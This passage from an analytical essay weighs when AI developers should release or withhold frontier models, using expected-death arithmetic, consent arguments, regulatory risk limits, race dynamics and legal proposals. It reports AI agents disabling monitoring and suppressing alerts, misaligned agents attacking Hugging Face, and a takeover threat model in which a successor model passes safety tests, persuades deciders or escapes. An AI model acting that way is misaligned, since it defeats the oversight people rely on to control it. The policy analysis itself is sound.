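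A more serious problem is the assumption that generations are alike. GPT-2 was incapable of a takeover, so its harmlessness is no evidence of whether a developer can control a model that is capable of one. If only the last two of the ten generations had been capable of serious harm, the relevant record would have two entries, and Laplace's rule would give 1 in 4. As models become more capable, a growing share of the safe record comes from models too weak to test the developer's judgement.

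### When to believe a warning or an assurance

A developer's warning deserves more weight if outsiders have confirmed its earlier warnings of the same kind. OpenAI was right about Astra, so its next warning about hacking should carry more weight. OpenAI has not earned the same trust for its judgements about whether a model will behave well.

A developer with a poor record can still give a credible warning if the warning is specific and the developer gives something up by making it. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could believe that something was wrong without trusting the company's safety culture, because it was giving up a product it had planned to sell.

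A developer's assurance is credible only if its record shows that it is honest and that it notices serious problems. Anthropic's disclosures are a good reason to believe that it usually reports the bad news it knows about. But it overlooked several break-ins by its models until another company's failure prompted it to look, so its statement that it has found nothing serious deserves less confidence. The same applies to OpenAI, which missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Google DeepMind has published too little about its failures for outsiders to know how well it detects them.

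If the staff behind a developer's good judgements leave, outsiders also have less reason to expect equally good ones from their successors. Axios reports that OpenAI recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its AI safety teams.

A developer's assurance about a new model is more credible if the developer has a history of finding its own failures before outsiders do, and if people with independent access have confirmed that its methods still work on that model. Without that confirmation, the developer's record mostly shows how well it judged weaker models.

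## How the judgement should affect release

A developer with honest evidence and a good record still has to decide how much risk is too much. Most company frameworks leave this question open because they list dangerous abilities instead of acceptable probabilities. If a developer had a credible estimate of the probability that its next model would kill everyone, it could start by multiplying that probability by the world's population to get the expected number of deaths.

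### Expected harm and the cost of delay

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals 8,200 expected deaths. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, made a similar calculation for GPT-5 just before its release and called the result "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a new model would speed up that work, delaying its release will mean that some people die because its benefits came too late.

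Let *N* be the number of people alive, Δ*p* the amount by which a delay lowers the chance of extinction, *B* the number of lives the model would save in each year of use, and *t* the length of the delay in years. The delay saves more lives than it costs if:

$$N \times \Delta p > B \times t$$

Nobody knows *B*. Suppose that it is 100,000 and that the delay would remove the risk completely. The last three probabilities in this table are the average risks per release from the 2022 forecasts and Hubinger's estimate:

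| Chance that the release kills everyone | Expected deaths | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | 30 days |
| 1 in 410,000 (superforecasters) | 20,000 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 51,000 (AI experts) | 160,000 | 19 months |
| 1 in 1,900 (Hubinger) | 4.3 million | 43 years |

The answer ranges from less than an hour to half a lifetime, so a developer can't justify a release by its benefits alone. But a delay helps only as much as it reduces the risk. If waiting a month removes a tenth of a one-in-a-million risk, it saves 820 expected lives and loses about 8,300. *B* should count only the benefit the new model adds beyond existing models, and the developer has a commercial reason to overestimate that benefit.

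This calculation is less trustworthy for very small probabilities. Häggström would not object to a release with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, because crossing a street probably carries a larger one. Small events can have enormous consequences, as when a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Counting future generations makes small risks matter much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into ten billion expected deaths. Decision theorists disagree about whether anyone should act on figures that come from multiplying tiny probabilities by vast outcomes. Häggström therefore gives the 8,000 expected deaths serious weight without treating them as decisive, and he sees no need to bring in future generations when everyone now alive is in danger.

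### When a test is worth the wait

A developer is more likely to think that its model is probably harmless but might be quite dangerous than to know that the risk is exactly one in a million. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the model poses no extinction risk and a 1% chance that it poses a risk of 1 in 10,000. The average risk is still one in a million, and an immediate release would still cause 8,200 expected deaths.

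Suppose a one-week test would show which kind of model it is. If delay leads to 100,000 deaths a year, a week's delay leads to about 1,900. There is also a 1% chance that the model is dangerous and the developer spends a year repairing it, which adds 1,000 expected deaths. The total is 2,900, far below the 8,200 expected deaths from releasing the model without the test. If every model carried the same one-in-a-million risk, the test would reveal nothing new. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore a reason to test, even when the average risk stays the same.

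Testing before release reduces expected deaths only if the test catches more than about 27% of dangerous models. With a test that caught half of them, the total would be about 6,500 expected deaths. Few developers could say whether their tests for misaligned behaviour reach the 27% threshold.

Most of the test's value comes from running it before release. A developer can't recall published weights, and it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers only if someone is still able to do so after the first serious failure.

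### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

A calculation of expected harm leaves out who chose to run the risk. Häggström illustrates this problem with a taxi driver who reaches a canal as the bridge begins to rise and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that a company releasing a powerful model has even more reason for restraint, because it doesn't know the probability, it is risking eight billion lives instead of four, and it hasn't asked the people it puts at risk.

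Häggström does not conclude that a developer may never impose risk. In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto, but if everyone had a veto over large engineering projects, hardly any could go ahead. He asks instead for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show before deployment that the risk is small. He thinks they have failed to do so and that their present course is morally impermissible.

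One reply is that some risk of extinction is worth accepting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help avert them. Häggström calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter". He says only that his own is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

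Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 of them (0.98³⁵). At twenty releases a year, developers would reach 35 in less than two years. Keeping the total risk across 200 releases to 2% would require limiting the risk of each one to about 1 in 9,900.

A better objection is that delay also harms people without their consent. Someone who dies of a disease that a withheld model would have helped cure did not agree to the delay. Although that person cannot recover from the delay, humanity can, and it could not recover from extinction. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to ask the public about both risks than to let a company choose between them.

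Democratic consent would be hard to obtain in practice. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who says voters in November's midterm elections sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". That message doesn't show whether voters would accept the risk of a particular model. An American election also excludes about 96% of the people who would share the risk.

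The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for going ahead without public consent. Physicists had considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead. A 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's release of GPT-4, when the company's report on the model's ability to copy itself also called for further research.

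### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other dangerous industries often set a limit on risk in advance. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning they must keep adding protections until any more would cost too much for the safety they bring.

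None of these rules transfers easily to extinction. If regulators applied the British figures unchanged to the death of everyone, they would be treating 8,200 expected deaths a year as broadly acceptable. They could instead adjust for severity by limiting an AI model to the same number of expected deaths per hour as an airliner. An airliner with 200 people aboard that just meets the American limit causes 0.0000002 expected deaths per hour from that failure, so the model's extinction risk could be no more than about 1 in 5 trillion a year.

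Nobody could show that a model meets such a limit. Even aircraft engineers would need about three billion flight-hours without a failure to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion limit by testing alone, so they rely mainly on design. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that passing tests is only one part of the argument. They criticise AI safety cases that start from a finished model in which the developer has found no problem. AI developers have a harder task than aircraft engineers because training gives them much less control over how their product works.

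Another problem with the "reasonably practicable" rule is that it could demand almost everything or very little, depending on how it is applied. Suppose a society will pay $2 million to prevent one death. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth $16.4 billion, and lowering it by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1.6 trillion. If future generations count as well, almost no precaution is too expensive, and the rule becomes a ban. But if a company decides what is practicable by what it can afford while keeping up with its rivals, the rule may require very little.

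AI companies use capability thresholds partly to avoid these calculations. Staff can test whether a model has reached a threshold, but Ziosi and colleagues object that thresholds measure whether harm is possible and leave out how likely it is. Thresholds also set no higher standard for extinction than for the much smaller disasters they were written for, so a model that might help to kill billions of people could need only the same safeguards as one that might help to kill thousands.

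Some proposals would make thresholds stricter. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that testers miss, later improvements to a model and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends margins, and recommends that government, universities and civil society help set the thresholds.

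A numerical limit would be useful even though nobody could prove that a model meets it. A developer that had to compare its estimate with 1 in 9,900, for example, could no longer just call the risk "low".

### "Our rivals will release anyway"

A developer may argue that its release adds little danger because a rival will soon offer a similar model. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Developers measure this against different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models.

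Suppose that developers A and B each have a model that criminals could use to cause a catastrophe. One model gives criminals most of what they need, so a second adds little. The total risk is:

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0% | 1% |
| **A releases** | 1% | 1.2% |

If A expects B to release, A sees its own release as adding only 0.2% risk. B reasons the same way about A, so both release. The total risk is 1.2%, but the two developers together accept responsibility for only 0.4%. Neither counts the remaining 0.8%, because each assumes the other would have caused it anyway.

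The gap grows if the developers repeat this with each generation. After five generations at 1.2% each, the total risk is about 5.9%, while each developer has counted about 1% as its own. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total danger rises unnoticed because each developer measures from a moving baseline.

Each developer's arithmetic is correct, so the argument has some force. Its weak point is the prediction about what the rival will do. Suppose both developers refuse to add more than 0.5% to the total risk. If A expects B to withhold, releasing would add 1%, so A withholds, and B can reason the same way. Both could therefore end up withholding as easily as releasing. In this example, A releases only if it thinks B is more than about 63% likely to release, so a credible promise from B to wait could change A's decision.

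The argument is also much weaker for misalignment than for misuse. If each model has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the second release raises the total risk from 1% to 1.99%. A's release adds almost as much risk whether or not B releases a model, because the two models do not substitute for each other as hacking tools do.

Developers can also influence one another. Amodei says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies nearly always become more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Häggström accepts that "someone else will do it" helps explain why companies race, but says it does not excuse them for racing.

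### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers that ignore the race can release models they shouldn't if each makes its own decision. Suppose five developers could release the same kind of dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one does so is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The most optimistic developer's judgement determines whether the model is released, and that developer is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

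The problem is worst for open weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can freely publish, after very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Nobody can then recall it. Researchers did much the same in 2019 when they published their own copy of GPT-2, although that model turned out to do little harm.

A developer that is ready to release a model while its peers are holding back similar ones should treat their caution as evidence that it has missed something. It could show them its test results, ask why they disagree, and follow the group's middle opinion instead of its own. Some of this would need government help because, as Amodei notes, some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

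The curse can also stop a safe model from being released. If five bodies can each veto a model and each has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one, there is a 41% chance that people lose a useful product or a defence against attack. For ordinary products, that would be a good reason to limit vetoes. But when the feared harm is extinction, a wrong release is so much worse than a wrong delay that the curse is a reason for caution. If the developer keeps using the withheld model internally, it is less clear which choice is cautious.

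### Does withholding a model reduce the risk?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that holding back only the public release may make things worse. It describes a possible AI takeover in two steps. First, a company uses a model internally to develop a more capable successor. Then the company releases the successor, which takes over if it is both able and inclined to.

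The essay argues that the decisive mistake comes before the release, although the catastrophe comes after it. The first model shapes its successor's aims, so if its own aims are bad, the successor's probably will be too. By the time the company considers releasing the successor, that model may be able to pass its safety tests, win over the people deciding, or escape. Commercial and international rivalry would also add pressure to release it. If the company checks models only before release, its main safeguard therefore comes when it is least likely to work.

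Withholding a model also has drawbacks, according to the essay. The public and most of government can't see how far AI has advanced, so they have less time to respond. Outside researchers can't study the strongest models or use them for safety work. The few people who control those models gain an advantage over everyone else, which they might use to take power. Giving access only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of release.

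The essay tentatively recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use. When models can do all or nearly all AI research, it would prefer companies to release each one before using it for their own research. It considers the objections and treats some of them as serious:

- **Misuse.** Delay probably lowers the risk of AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks in the near term. Its effect over the next one to five years is unclear, because public release also helps defenders to prepare.
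- **Faster research elsewhere.** Rivals can use a public model for their own AI research or train on its output. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest cost of public release.
- **A first step.** Delaying a release may make it easier to delay internal use later.

Later results have undermined the essay's judgement about misuse. The essay rated the risk of catastrophe from models like Claude Mythos Preview as quite low and argued that Anthropic should have released that model soon after training. By December, newer models were breaking into AISI's hardest test network in every completed run. Giving defenders a few months with such a model before attackers get one is now more valuable than it was in June.

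The central argument is stronger. Suppose a model carries a 0.3% risk from internal use and a 0.2% risk from public use. Withholding it permanently can lower the total only from 0.5% to 0.3%. If secrecy lets the company move faster with less scrutiny, and the internal risk rises to 0.5% as a result, the total is back at 0.5%. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so a later release date would not have prevented it.

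Keeping a model inside a company may not contain it either. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* warns that someone could steal or leak a dangerous model that a company had decided not to deploy. Meta's LLaMA model became public without Meta intending it. The centre wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

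The best argument for delay is therefore also an argument for slowing development. Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He worries that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

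Anthropic has since introduced two internal delays. Stanton reports that the company waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research to improve later ones, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These delays address the danger the essay describes, although two weeks is a short time to find a flaw that a model might be hiding.

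### Who should decide

The developer has the model first, knows the most about it and can stop it fastest, but also has the most to gain from releasing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Newman and colleagues note that makers of food and medicines are not allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety.

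Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, can publicly contradict a company's risk rating, which makes a bad decision more embarrassing. But they have no power to stop a release.

Governments can compel companies, and Amodei now wants them to. He told readers of his November essay that effective legislation should have five central elements. Stanton gives the details:

1. Companies would assess the risk whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
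2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block public releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
3. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. For example, a company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.
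5. The law would also moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the suggested wait at 60 to 90 days. It also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Under their proposal, companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI.

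Amodei wants a law mainly because one careless company could endanger everyone, even if all the others were careful. The two-developer example and the unilateralist's curse both describe this problem, and a binding rule would solve more of it than voluntary restraint would. Amodei's second and fourth proposals would also cover internal use, which most arguments about release dates overlook.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that testing and assessment are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb, and that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right about the costs, since a $50 million compliance bill would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $50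 billion and 50% from one that earns $100 million.

Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by applying the strictest duties only to frontier models, which small companies can rarely afford to train. Smaller models would escape those duties, even though people can download and customise them and remove their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note. But the duties would still cover the models most likely to be the first that could take control. Sacks's objection also applies more to the cost of assessments than to a waiting period, which would mainly slow the leading companies.

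Government decisions can also go wrong. The White House's review of GPT-5.6 did not prevent copies of the model from joining the attack on Hugging Face. Officials may lack expertise, favour some companies or want a powerful model for themselves. A public procedure that requires officials to give reasons and allows appeals would reduce some of these dangers. A government's power to block a model also wouldn't bind developers in other countries. To address this, Amodei would deny China advanced chips and access to foreign data centres, and seek coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

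### What the law requires now

Existing laws mostly require developers to assess risk and explain their judgement. *Beware delaying public deployment* summarises the main duties:

| Law | Which models | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, by developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a report before public release, covering catastrophic risk, evaluations and the role of outside evaluators |
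| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar, from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | By default, those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the authorities, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it against theft and attack |

Under California's law, a developer can release a model without the state's approval, even if outsiders find its published assessment weak. The EU law is stricter because developers must reduce the risks as well as report them. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps them comply, are also expected to explain why they decided to proceed.

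Federal law may change after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI, but he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. In September, the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. By early December, VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement.

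### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also influence a developer's decisions, though usually after something has gone wrong. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He argues this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law, and he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

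*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI's internal warnings in May, June and early July give this claim some support. Bonta also called the attack one of "80 known incidents" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. If the problem is that widespread, OpenAI may have a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but the complaint also supports rules that cover every laboratory.

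The suit bears on the *Beware* essay's concern that liability would delay public releases without affecting what companies do internally, because internal use causes no direct harm. Here, an internal test did harm an outside company, and the state is asking a court to change how OpenAI develops its models. If Bonta wins, developers will have a financial reason to control models they have not released.

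Lawsuits are seriously limited here because they usually need a smaller harm to come first, and no court could compensate anyone for extinction. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Companies that see their disclosures used against them may publish less, unless the law requires them to report such failures.

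### What each position would recommend

The right action depends on how worried a developer is and on how good its evidence is. A low estimate based on weak evidence calls for different action from a low estimate that outsiders have tested. The table applies four of the positions above to a developer's next model, and some entries extend an argument to a case its author did not discuss:

| Concern and evidence | Minimise expected harm | Häggström: consent and burden of proof | *Beware delaying public deployment* | Amodei's proposals |
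|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low concern, strong evidence | Release and keep monitoring | Release if the public has agreed to this kind of risk | Release soon, so that outsiders can study and use the model | Release after the required assessment and outside tests |
| Low concern, weak evidence | First run any test that is likely enough to catch a dangerous model | Wait until the developer has shown that the risk is small | Usually release, but examine internal use at least as closely | Let licensed testers and embedded evaluators check the judgement |
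| High concern, weak evidence | Delay while tests could still change the decision, and do not publish the weights | Do not release, and stop building stronger models | Slow development and internal use along with release | Wait before using the model for research, and let the government block it if the risk is unacceptable |
| High concern, strong evidence | Withhold the model and stop any internal use that carries the risk | Stop, with binding rules for every developer | Stop internal use too, and consider whether such a model is safe to train | Let the government block release, internal use and further training |
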